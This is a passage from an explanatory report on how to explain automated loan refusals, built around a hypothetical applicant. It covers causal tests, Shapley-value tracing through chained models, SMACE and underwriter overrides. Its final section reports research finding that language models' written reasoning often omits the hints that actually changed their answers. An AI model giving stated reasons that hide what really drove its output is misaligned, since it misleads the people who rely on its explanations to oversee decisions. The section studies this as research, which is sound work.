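The 37% floor affects the result because, without it, a lower ratio alone could satisfy both steps for Dana. At 36.25% the lender score reaches 55 and the case goes to an underwriter, and at 23.75% it reaches 60 and the lender approves the loan. With the same debts, those ratios correspond to monthly incomes of about $6,345 and $9,685. Without the floor, the ratio is the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive one. The bureau score and the time in the job are no longer reasons of either kind, although they were the two largest items in the attribution of the lender's model.

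The refusal is thus overdetermined by the steps, since either one would have produced it without the other. The ratio was necessary, however, because both the rule and the score use it. An analyst who replays only the steps would find two tied causes, but varying the facts would show that the ratio passes the but-for test.

The result also depends on which values the analyst allows each fact to take. If the range is unlimited, nearly doubling Dana's income counts as a way to reverse the decision, so a lender that reports reasons of this kind should record the ranges it used. The allowed values must also be consistent with links between facts. For example, the card balance affects both the ratio and the bureau score. Tracing scores back to such facts is a separate task.

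### Stopping at the first refusal or running every step

When a pipeline stops at the first refusal, the cause is clear but any later obstacles stay hidden. If Dana learned only about the 43% rule and raised her income just enough to satisfy it, her application would then fail the thresholds, as it did at an income of $5,349.

Lenders stop early to save money, which is also why they run cheap rules first. If a credit report costs $10 and the 43% rule, which needs only the application form, refuses 20 of every 100 applicants, ordering reports for those 20 anyway adds $200. It also means collecting more data about people the lender has already refused, and a credit check may leave an inquiry on their files. Having an underwriter assess the refused applications would cost far more.

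Patent offices face the same choice. Under *Piecemeal Examination* (2015), a section of the US patent office's manual (MPEP), examiners should ordinarily reject a claim on all the valid grounds available instead of raising them one at a time. That makes sense where applicants usually revise and try again, as many people who need a loan also do.

Dana's lender can easily compare 51.1 with 55, because it already computes a score for every application. More generally, a lender could continue after a refusal through the automated steps that take little computation and skip those that require new data or staff time. The record must then mark the later results as produced after the decision. Otherwise both steps will appear to have refused the application, and a backup will appear to be a joint cause.

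### Steps that depend on other applicants

Replaying a single case can mislead when applicants compete. Suppose the lender keeps the 43% rule but replaces its thresholds with a budget for two loans a week, which go to the highest-scoring applicants who pass the rule. Three people apply besides Dana. Ana scores 62 and Ben scores 50, both with ratios under 43%. Cal scores 58 with a ratio of 45%. The rule removes Dana and Cal, so Ana and Ben get the loans.

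If the lender replays the decision with an exception to the rule for Dana, her 51.1 beats Ben's 50 and she gets a loan, which suggests that the rule was decisive. But if the lender abolishes the rule for everyone, Cal returns as well, the loans go to Ana and Cal, and Dana is refused. Both replays are correct, so a lender has to say which it ran.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect when the system did not recommend the film *Mary Poppins* to a particular user. One search method had never nominated the film, but it was partly responsible for the exclusion because it had supported competing films. When they switched off three other methods, the film was still excluded. When they switched off this one too, the film moved to sixth place.

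Some steps depend on earlier cases rather than on competing applicants. A fraud check might refuse the third application from one address within a week. If that application were replayed a month later, with the count back at zero, the check would pass it. The record therefore needs to include the count at the time of the decision or, where applicants compete, the ranking and the cut-off.

### Which test fits which question

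The rule trace and the account of pre-emption fit a US denial notice best, because the official commentary ties the reasons to the component that produced the denial. On this view, Dana's bureau score and time in the job were not reasons for her denial, because the thresholds were never applied. This supports her side of the argument over whether the lender may add them to the notice, although the commentary adopts no theory of causation. The case for naming factors from both steps would be much stronger if both had run and either could have produced a denial.

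A court deciding who is liable for a loss may use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In Halpern's summary, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. The test handles joint causes well but has trouble with backups. In one case Halpern discusses, Pamela drinks poisoned tea and someone shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make the poisoner a cause of it. The legal scholar Richard Wright replies that the set must also include her being alive when the poison took effect. Similarly, Dana's application must still have been open when the thresholds applied, and it was not. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient" that would justify adding this condition. According to Du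 and Chen, their method gives the same results as the NESS test in systems where adding a cause never prevents the outcome.

An engineer deciding what to change needs the full table of replays more than a single cause. If the lender dropped the 43% rule because the trace identified it as the cause, Dana would still be refused. The degree of responsibility also identifies steps that matter only once another step is removed, and the but-for test misses those steps.

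Contrastive reasons serve an applicant best, because each one is a set of facts whose change could be enough to reverse the refusal. With the 37% floor, "your debt-to-income ratio was too high" would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but Dana could still be refused however far she lowered the ratio. "Your ratio, together with either your bureau score or your time in the job" would tell her what she has to change.

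## Tracing a score back through chained models and rules

Dana's lender score of 51.1 depends partly on the bureau's score of 655, which depends on a card balance and a missed payment. To name those facts as factors in its own score, the lender has to divide that score among its inputs, then divide the bureau score's share among the bureau's inputs. Shapley values can do each division, but combining the two requires an extra rule.

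### The Shapley formula

For input i out of n inputs, the average over arrival orders that defines the Shapley value is:

```
φᵢ = sum over all S of  [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have arrived. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For C in the earlier example, A + B + 10AC + 10BC, the fractions are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for A alone and B alone, and 1/3 for A and B together, and the formula again gives 10.

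By efficiency, the values add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs), which is the applicant's score minus the baseline's.

To calculate v(S) for a model, Chen and colleagues build a mixed applicant, with the real person's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The main alternative estimates the missing inputs from those in S, using the correlations between them. It can therefore give credit to an input the model never uses, if that input is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that cited such an input on a notice would breach the US commentary, which allows only factors the system scored, so the mixed applicant is safer for lending.

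### The rescale rule

Chen and colleagues' method for chains of models, called DeepSHAP in the preprint and G-DeepSHAP in the version published in 2022, works backwards from the final score:

1. Divide the last model's gap among its inputs, including any scores from earlier models.
2. Take the share that went to an earlier model's score, and divide it by the gap between the person's and the baseline's values of that score. The result is the effect of one point of the earlier score on the final one.
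3. Divide the earlier model's own gap among its inputs, and multiply each share by the result of step 2.
4. Repeat until only facts about the person remain.

For Dana, the baseline is again the comfortably approved applicant, with a bureau score of 750 and a lender score of 73. Dana's bureau score is 95 points lower, which reduces her lender score by 9.5 points, or 0.1 for each bureau point. Of the 95 points, 50 come from card utilisation and 45 from the missed payment.

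| Fact | Dana | Baseline | Bureau points lost | Lender points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | 8 months | 24 months | – | 8.0 |
| Card utilisation | 80% | 30% | 50 | 5.0 |
| Missed payment | 6 months ago | None in 24 months | 45 | 4.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 46% | 35% | – | 4.4 |
| Total | | | 95 | 21.9 |

The bureau score was the largest item when the lender explained only its own model. Once the bureau score is split among its own inputs, time in the job is the largest. The total is still 21.9, and Chen and colleagues prove that it stays the same at every stage of the tracing, however long the chain.

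This list explains the score of 51.1 but not the refusal, because the ratio that triggered the 43% rule comes last on it. A list like this would explain the refusal in the version of the case where Dana earns $5,349 and the score threshold refuses her. In that version the ratio takes 3.2 points off her score, and the other three figures stay the same.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule gives true Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Both formulas in Dana's pipeline are weighted sums once months are capped at 24, so the figures in the table are exact.

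With other models the rule is an approximation, because it assumes that every point lost on the earlier score has the same effect on the later one. Suppose the lender dropped the 0.1 weight and gave a flat 10 points to anyone with a bureau score of at least 702. Dana would get nothing and the baseline applicant would get 10. The rule would split the 10-point loss 50 to 45, attributing 5.3 points to card utilisation and 4.7 to the missed payment. But giving the baseline applicant only Dana's card utilisation would lower their bureau score to 700 and lose them the 10 points, whereas giving them only her missed payment would leave it at 705 and lose them nothing. Shapley values calculated on the two formulas together attribute all 10 points to card utilisation. The traced version could therefore list the missed payment on Dana's notice even though it made no difference.

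Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, under which two systems that always give the same outputs get the same explanations. If Dana's lender and bureau merged their two formulas into one program, no applicant's score would change, but the explanations could.

Even in a linear chain, the method can fail when an applicant's score ties with the baseline. An applicant with no card balance and a missed payment twelve months ago has a bureau score of 720 − 0 + 30 = 750, the same as the baseline applicant. Step 2 would then divide by zero, so the method sets the result to zero and passes nothing back. The applicant actually gained 3.0 points from low card utilisation and lost 3.0 to the missed payment, but the explanation would show neither. Credit scores are usually whole numbers, so ties can't be very rare. A lender with a simple formula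 could avoid the problem by passing back the weight of 0.1 directly.

Chen and colleagues compare each person with many baselines and average the results, which makes a single tie matter less. Their main reason is that comparing against a single "average applicant" gives wrong answers for models that are not linear. The cap on months in the job shows this. Suppose the baseline group has two people, one who has just started a job and one who has been in theirs for 48 months. Dana's 8 months earn her 4 points more than the first and 8 fewer than the second, so on average she is 2 points behind. But the average of the two people is 24 months, and Dana is 8 points behind an applicant with 24 months. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 baselines were enough for stable results. Who belongs in the group is a separate choice, and it affects which reasons appear in the notice.

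### Dividing the work between the lender and the bureau

The method is attractive for credit mainly because no firm has to hand over its model. The lender would explain its own score and send the bureau the 9.5 points attributed to the bureau score. The bureau would divide them into 5.0 and 4.5 and return those figures to the lender, which would combine them with its own. Chen and colleagues require that the firms agree to cooperate and use the same baselines. The ECOA puts no duty on the bureau, so in the United States its cooperation would probably depend on its contract with the lender.

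A mismatch in baselines is easy to miss because the total is still right. Suppose the bureau compared Dana with its best possible customer, who scores 780, instead of the lender's baseline applicant. Card utilisation would account for 80 of the 125 points between them and the missed payment for 45, so the 9.5 would split into 6.1 and 3.4. The missed payment would then rank below the debt-to-income ratio, which contributes 4.4, when it should rank just above it.

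The models are also less private than they seem. The bureau knows that Dana's score is 95 points below the baseline's, so it can work out from a share of 9.5 that the lender gives each bureau point a weight of 0.1. The lender can divide the 5.0 it receives by that weight to get 50 bureau points. If it has both applicants' card utilisation from their credit reports, it learns that the bureau deducts one point per percentage point. A complex model would reveal less in each case, but a lender sends a bureau many cases.

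### The test on home-equity loans

Chen and colleagues tried the method on the HELOC dataset, a set of real, anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines that the scoring company FICO released for a competition. The task was to predict whether a borrower would repay within two years. They divided 22 features among three imaginary firms. A fraud model made of decision trees used three features about when the applicant had opened accounts. A credit model, a small neural network, used nine, mostly about payment history. The bank's model, also made of trees, used the remaining ten features and the scores from the other two models. Its test AUC was 0.681, so given one borrower who repaid and one who did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time.

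They explained 1,000 applicants, each against 100 baselines. To check the explanations, they set the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions to average values and measured how much the prediction changed. The traced values did about as well as those from KernelSHAP and IME, and much better than those from LIME. KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by sampling and need access to all three models. The method was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about ten times faster than LIME.

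The experiment simplifies a real lending chain. The "fraud" model predicted repayment, like the other two, and one team held all three models, so no companies had to cooperate. The original data contained a real outside score, ExternalRiskEstimate, but the team removed it because it was opaque. They had nobody who could trace its share of the final score back to its inputs, and a lender whose credit bureau declines to take part would have the same problem.

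Chen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for debugging models and finding patterns that deserve a closer look. For high-stakes decisions, they think it may be better to calculate exact values or use a model simple enough to read directly. They say neither option is feasible when several firms keep their credit models private, and they offer their method as a promising direction there. Refusing someone a loan is a high-stakes decision, so a lender with complex models that used this approximation to explain refusals would be using it for the purpose Chen and colleagues are most cautious about.

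A finance study gives some evidence of how far traced values drift from directly calculated ones. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, used local slopes instead of the rescale rule to trace the features of two trading models through later calculations, including turnover, returns and trading costs, to the portfolio's risk-adjusted return. For a neural network, the traced values had a correlation of about 0.90 with Shapley values estimated directly on the final result. For a model made of decision trees, the type the bank used in the home-equity test, the correlation was only about 0.76, low enough that factors could easily change places in a short list of reasons. Liang and colleagues also found that some features raised returns before costs but lowered them afterwards, because they made the model trade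 too much, so explaining the model alone would have got the direction of their effect wrong.

### Facts that reach the score by more than one path

The debt-to-income ratio is a calculation, so the rescale rule can be applied to it as another step in the chain. Suppose the baseline applicant also earns $5,000 a month and has card limits of $10,000, and so owes $3,000 on cards. The baseline applicant then pays a minimum of $90 a month on cards and $1,660 on other debts. Dana pays $150 more on her cards and $400 more on her other debts, which add 3 and 8 percentage points to her ratio. At 0.4 lender points per percentage point, she loses 1.2 points for the higher card payment and 3.2 for the other debts.

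The card balance therefore lowers Dana's lender score by 6.2 points, 5.0 through the bureau score and 1.2 through the ratio. Her lender score rises by the same amount, from 51.1 to 57.3, in the version of the case in which she pays off $5,000 of the balance. The list of factors is now time in the job (8.0), card balance (6.2), missed payment (4.5) and other debts (3.2). The debt-to-income ratio is no longer on the list, although the 43% rule tests it. A lender that always traces back as far as it can may leave out the one item its notice must contain.

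All three lists of Dana's factors are correct, and they differ only in how finely they divide the same facts. Even with one model, a SHAP explanation depends on choices like this. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and changed only how its inputs were represented. When they grouped age into bands, its weight in one person's explanation fell from 0.99 to 0.37, moving it from first place to fifth. In some cases age moved as many as 20 places. They warn that a firm could do this on purpose to hide the influence of age or race. In a chain, a lender could get a similar effect by breaking an awkward score into a dozen small facts, none of which would make the list. Fixing the level of detail before anyone applies would prevent this.

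Facts can also cause one another outside the formulas. Perhaps Dana missed the payment because her new job paid its first wages late. The rescale rule would still assign the 4.5 points to the missed payment, because it uses only the formulas. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which facts influence which. Two of these methods, Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, start from the facts with no causes in the graph and give the others no independent credit. They would assign all 4.5 points to the job change, even if Dana could have paid from savings. The paper's own method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows instead of the facts, so the missed payment keeps whatever part the job change does not explain.

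DAG-SHAP did better than the older methods in the paper's experiments, but somebody has to draw the graph first, and a lender has no reliable way to know why Dana missed a payment. These limits hardly matter for a US notice, because its reasons must relate to the factors that the system scored, but they matter more to anyone advising Dana on what to change.

### Models combined by rules

The rescale rule does not handle fixed conditions such as the 43% limit. SMACE, the method that Lopardo and colleagues propose, is for systems in which several models feed a set of conditions. It gives each fact j a total contribution:

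```
eⱼ = rⱼ + sum over models m of ( rₘ × φ̂ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ )
```

Here rⱼ is the fact's contribution through any condition that tests it directly, and rₘ is the contribution of model m's output through the condition that tests that output. The last term, φ̂, is the fact's share of model m's output. To calculate the shares, SMACE takes KernelSHAP values by default, drops their signs, and scales them to add up to 1.

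To find r, SMACE scales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 over the training data and measures how far the case is from the cut-off. If the case meets the condition, r is 1 minus the distance. If it fails, r is the distance minus 1, so a narrow miss scores close to −1 and a wide miss close to 0. In the earlier three-condition example, SHAP and LIME gave both failures equal weight. SMACE gives −0.9 to the narrow miss, −0.5 to the wider one and +0.8 to the condition the case met.

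Lopardo and colleagues then add two models to the same example, with x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.1 and x₃ = 0.4. The first calculates x₂ + 2x₃, which must be at least 1. The second calculates 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃, which must not exceed 600. SMACE gives x₃ a contribution of −0.54, while SHAP and LIME give it small positive values. Lopardo and colleagues consider the negative sign correct, because x₃ helps push the second model to 770, over its limit. But the first model comes to 0.9, which is too low, and x₃ would have to rise to fix that. Someone told only that x₃ counted against them would not know whether to raise or lower it, and they could not find out from SMACE's output, because SMACE has already dropped the signs of the shares.

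Treating a fact as more important when it is nearer its cut-off is also a questionable way to explain a refusal. Suppose a lender requires a debt-to-income ratio of at most 43% and at least 12 months in the job, and an applicant has a ratio of 70% and 11 months in the job. If ratios in the training data run from 0 to 100% and job lengths from 0 to 240 months, SMACE gives the ratio −0.73 and job length −0.996. It therefore ranks job length as more important, but meeting that condition would take only one more month and would not reverse the refusal. When applicants have to meet every condition, the one they are furthest from meeting is often the hardest to fix. Nearness measures how little it would take to meet one condition, which is more useful to an underwriter looking for borderline cases than to the applicant.

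The scaling also makes the contribution sensitive to outliers in the training data. If a single applicant in that data had a ratio of 600%, the range would stretch and the contribution of the 70% ratio would go from −0.73 to about −0.96, although neither the applicant being scored nor the rule had changed.

Lopardo and colleagues tested SMACE on three systems. For each system, they took 100 cases that had failed the rules, randomly altered the facts each method marked as negative, and counted how often the altered cases passed.

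- Cancer treatment, with 30 continuous measurements and one model. SMACE found the relevant facts better than SHAP and LIME.
- Fraud checks on simulated mobile payments. SMACE and SHAP did equally well, because the direct conditions mattered much more than the model.
- Retention offers at a phone company, with two models and many categorical facts, such as the type of tariff. The three methods' error bars overlapped.

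The test shows whether a method picks out the right set of facts, but not whether it ranks them correctly, and the ranking is SMACE's main addition.

SMACE does not yet cover chains like Dana's, in which one model feeds another. For future work, its inventors suggest weighting each model by what it contributes to the models after it. The rescale rule already supplies such weights, so the two methods can be combined. If ratios and lender scores both run from 0 to 100, Dana misses the 43% limit by 0.03 of the range and the threshold of 55 by 0.039, which gives contributions of −0.97 and −0.96. The first belongs entirely to the debt-to-income ratio, and the second is divided among the four traced facts. The totals are −1.16 for the debt-to-income ratio, −0.35 for time in the job, −0.22 for card utilisation and −0.20 for the missed payment.

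This is the first attribution to rank the ratio highest. It would be a fair summary if the lender had applied both steps. But the pipeline stopped at the rule, so the −0.96 contribution comes from a threshold that nobody applied, and only the −0.97 should remain.

### Explaining the whole pipeline at once

A lender with access to every step could skip the tracing and calculate Shapley values directly on the final outcome. For Dana this takes 16 runs, one for each way of mixing her four facts with the baseline applicant's. The table compares each fact's share of the refusal with the points it took off her traced score.

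| Fact | Income $5,000: points lost | Income $5,000: share of refusal | Income $5,349: points lost | Income $5,349: share of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 1/4 |
| Card utilisation | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1/4 |
| Missed payment | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1/4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 4.4 | 1 | 3.2 | 1/4 |

With Dana's original income, only the whole-pipeline calculation gives the right answer. The pipeline refuses every mixture that includes her ratio. Without it, her other three facts lower the score only to 55.5, which would go to an underwriter. With the higher income, the pipeline refuses only when all four facts are Dana's, since replacing any one of them lifts the score above 55. The whole-pipeline calculation then gives all four facts equal weight, so the lender would have no basis for choosing its principal reasons. The traced score does rank the facts. Which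 calculation is more useful therefore depends on whether the refusal came from a rule or a score.

The computation needed grows quickly with the number of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values require every combination of features and are NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large cases. The 22 features in the home-equity test have about 4.2 million combinations, so using 100 baselines would take roughly 420 million runs of the pipeline for one applicant. Practical tools sample the combinations instead, so two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different values and, where factors are close, rank them differently.

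Sampling also creates applicants who would never normally reach the later steps. A lender that has always refused ratios above 43% has no repayment data above that level, so its model's output at 46% is a guess extrapolated from lower ratios. This also affects the traced score if the lender built its model from past loans.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends explaining each stage of a pipeline separately and not expecting a single end-to-end attribution to stay accurate beyond three stages. It studies systems that fetch documents and then write an answer from them, in several independent stages. It proves that for any attribution method, there is some pipeline on which the error grows at least in proportion to the number of stages. The proof uses pipelines designed to defeat attribution, and real ones may be much easier to explain.

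### Dividing credit among the steps

The Shapley formula can also treat each step in the chain as an input. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) does this for forecasts of credit losses, which combine separate models of how many borrowers default, how much the lender loses on each default and how many borrowers repay early. A model counts as included when its estimate replaces the actual figure.

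Suppose a lender forecast a default rate of 4% and a loss of 50% on each default, but the actual figures were 5% and 40%. The forecast and actual losses are both $2 per $100 lent because the two errors cancel out. Starting from the actual figures, replacing the default rate with its forecast lowers the loss by $0.40 if it is replaced first and by $0.50 if it is replaced second. The default-rate model's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −$0.45, and the other model's is +$0.45.

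Positive and negative contributions to a decision can also offset each other. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited an experimental pipeline that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions. A language model judges each case, a gate cancels the model's flags if the regulations the model cites do not support them, and a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90. They switched the components on and off in every combination. Over 120 cases, the pipeline flagged a transaction with an average probability of 0.587. The fixed rule contributed +0.554, or about 94% of this, even though the pipeline writes a justification that cites regulations. The language model contributed +0.119, and the gate contributed −0.087 because it cancelled most of the model's flags.

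These values describe what a component contributes across all the ways of switching the others on and off, not what it did in one case. Chaughule and colleagues also tried a variant in which the fixed rule could clear a flag. In eight instances the gate had already rejected every flag, so the rule had nothing left to clear. Its Shapley value was still −1/6, while its value under the test for actual causation was 0. Likewise, the rule and the thresholds each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for Dana's refusal, whether or not the lender ever applied the thresholds.

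Chaughule and colleagues add a measure for information that reaches a decision by two routes, as Dana's debt-to-income ratio does through the 43% rule and through the lender score. They change the value used in one step and keep the old value in the other. Suppose Dana's ratio fell to 23.75%, the level at which the lender approves the loan. If only the rule uses the new ratio, her score stays at 51.1 and she is refused under the thresholds. If only the lender's model uses it, her score rises to 60 but she is still refused under the rule. Each route has zero effect on its own, although changing the ratio in both steps turns the refusal into an approval.

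## Explaining steps taken by people and by language models

A lender can rerun a formula on the same file and get the same answer every time. It cannot rerun an underwriter's judgment, and a language model may give a different answer each time it is run on the same file. Underwriters and language models can both give fluent explanations of their decisions, but those explanations may not describe what produced the decisions.

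### What the underwriter saw and wrote

In the gray-band version of Dana's case, she has paid off $5,000 of card debt, her lender score is 57.3, and an underwriter refuses the loan because eight months in her job is too short. The underwriter's screen would probably show her lender score, the 43% debt-to-income ratio, the bureau score of 705, the missed payment and an employment record. The decision record should keep the verdict, the stated reason, a copy of that screen and a log of the documents the underwriter opened, because US law ties the reasons to what the person actually reviewed.

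None of this shows which item decided the outcome. The underwriter may have been uneasy about the missed payment, or about an awkward phone call with Dana's employer, and then written down the reason that sounded most professional. The stated reason had also already counted against Dana in the lender's formula, which gave her 4 points for eight months in the job. Two years would have given her 12 points and raised her score to 65.3, and the file would not have gone to the underwriter.

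### Evidence on reasons people give afterwards

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

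Two of their other examples are closer to underwriting. In the first, 60 students estimated how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned what one person had done. Knowing this changed some estimates a lot and others not at all, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. A score on a screen could work the same way, so asking underwriters how far it influenced them may reveal little. In the second, students watched the same teacher behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made them find these traits irritating. Similarly, a bad impression of Dana might make an underwriter find eight months too short.

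Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. Time in the job is a plausible reason for refusing almost any applicant, so an underwriter could cite it whether or not it affected the decision.

Critics have disputed both the argument and the experiments. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated and relied on a wrong definition of causality and unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed one experiment, they found clear evidence that people had access to their own reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position itself caused the stocking choices. Someone who compares the pairs from left to right, and keeps the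 latest one unless it looks worse, will end up with the rightmost pair and can honestly say they didn't care where it was.

Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Unlike the participants who compared stockings, underwriters have practice and written criteria, and their decisions matter more. The experiments show that a sincere reason can be false, but they don't show how often an underwriter's sincere reason is false.

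### Following and overriding the score

An override is a decision against the system's recommendation. Dana's underwriter did not override the system, because it makes no recommendation at a score of 57.3. Approving her original application at 51.1 or refusing someone who scored 62 would have been an override.

Studies disagree about whether human judgment adds anything. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than the human process, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones, which lenders tend to leave to them. *Second Opinions* found that human review helped, using data from LendingClub, an online lender that picked some borrowers at random for human checks. The reviewers charged those borrowers more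 than others with identical visible credit profiles, and their adjustments predicted defaults that the AI had missed.

The difference may lie in what the person knows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more profit when they gathered more soft information, meaning details and impressions that do not appear in the accounts. They added less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms or had incentives that conflicted with the lender's, and an officer is unlikely to record tiredness as a reason for refusing a loan.

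Showing reviewers the model's reasons can help them choose which recommendations to reject. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluations, describes the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors behind a recommendation did not disagree with it much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to override. Useful overrides came mostly when the highlighted factors seemed to contradict one another, and they reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

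A lender learns much more when an underwriter approves someone the system would have refused than when the underwriter refuses someone the system would have approved. The lender can see whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Costello, Down and Mehta dealt with part of this problem by randomly choosing which of 428 lenders could adjust a machine-generated credit score. This allows a fair comparison between lenders with and without discretion, but it doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random share of them and accepting some extra defaults.

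### Ways to record a reviewer's reasons

Supervisors usually justify overrides in the reports, notes and emails that Fettke and colleagues list, some of which may never reach the decision record. Lenders have better options, though each has drawbacks.

| Method | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The underwriter picks factors before seeing the score | An extra step on every file | The referral itself gives away the score's range |
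| A list of reasons to choose from when deciding | A few seconds | The underwriter picks the nearest entry when the true one is missing |
| Free text | Several minutes, and text that is hard to compare | The underwriter writes a polished case for a decision already made |
| A second underwriter reviews the file | The time of another underwriter | The second underwriter copies the first, or explains a different decision |

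The first method is the only one that can show the score's influence. Dana's underwriter would note the factors for and against her and a provisional verdict, then see the score of 57.3 and either confirm or revise the verdict. If it went from "approve" to "refuse", the underwriter probably changed it because of the score. The lender can still show the model's factors at the second stage, keeping the benefit that Lu found. However, Dana's lender refers only scores from 55 to 60, so the underwriter can infer roughly what the score is from the referral alone. Mixing in some files already approved or refused on their scores would prevent this, but underwriters would spend time on cases that don't need them.

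Reasons recorded at the moment of decision are better than reasons recorded later, because people who describe their thinking after a task forget some of it and invent some. Choosing reasons from a list is quick, but it limits what the underwriter can say. If the list has no entry for "employer would not confirm the job", Dana's underwriter may tick "time in job", which is false but looks normal in the records. A short text box beside the list helps, but text alone is hard to count across hundreds of files.

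A second review tests whether the decision was reasonable, but it doesn't show why the first underwriter made it. If the second underwriter sees the first one's verdict, their agreement is weak evidence that the decision was reasonable. Even if the second underwriter doesn't see it and both refuse Dana, one may have refused because of the job and the other because of the missed payment. Giving one file in ten a blind second review would add about a tenth to underwriting time, but it would at least show how much decisions depend on which underwriter gets the file.

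### What one reviewer's past cases reveal

A lender can also check stated reasons against the reviewer's other decisions. Suppose Dana's underwriter has decided 200 gray-band files.

| Applicants | Files | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 months in the job | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| 12 months or more | 120 | 66 (55%) |
| Missed payment in the past two years | 100 | 78 (78%) |
| No missed payment | 100 | 36 (36%) |

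The underwriter approved 32 people with jobs as new as Dana's, and having a new job barely raised the refusal rate. A missed payment more than doubled it. "Time in job" therefore looks like a poor explanation of this underwriter's decisions, and a manager should ask about Dana's missed payment.

The table does not prove that the missed payment decided Dana's case. The groups may differ in other ways, so a careful comparison would match applicants on score and debt-to-income ratio, but that soon leaves only a handful of files. The data may also omit some of the underwriter's reasons. Liu used more than 30,000 loan contracts to compare a machine-learning rule with the decisions of loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender. Those officers gathered extra information by phone. Unless an officer writes down what they learned on a call, an analyst will see an unexplained refusal or attribute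 it to something else.

### Where lenders use language models in 2026

Banks now use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, which summarise a borrower's finances and risks for the people who approve the loan. They often do so without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that the Pennsylvania bank has run an AI pilot to close commercial loans in seven days instead of its usual 30 to 60. *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026), by the consultancy EY, describes a global bank that uses AI to review these loans' documents. Crosman's *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event* (2026) calls the three lenders' examples of generative AI more practical than transformational.

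These are largely the firms' own accounts, and most concern business loans. But consumer lending involves the same tasks of reading documents and summarising files. Either task can shape a decision without producing a score, so a lender may not think of it as a step.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the record a lender lacks for its underwriters. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that it did so in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

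*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models least often acknowledged hints that pointed to their own previous answer (35.5%) or gave someone else's opinion (53.9%). Loan files contain both kinds of material, such as an earlier draft of the memo or a colleague's note that the applicant looks weak.

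The evidence available for an explanation also depends on what the lender saves. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model's preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%. A lender that stores only the finished summary would therefore lose much of the evidence, and one that stores everything would still miss some. The figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", which would miss paraphrases.

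The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely. Training can improve the results, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a gain on one measure may not carry over to others. Lenders may be using newer models than these studies tested, and those could be better or worse.

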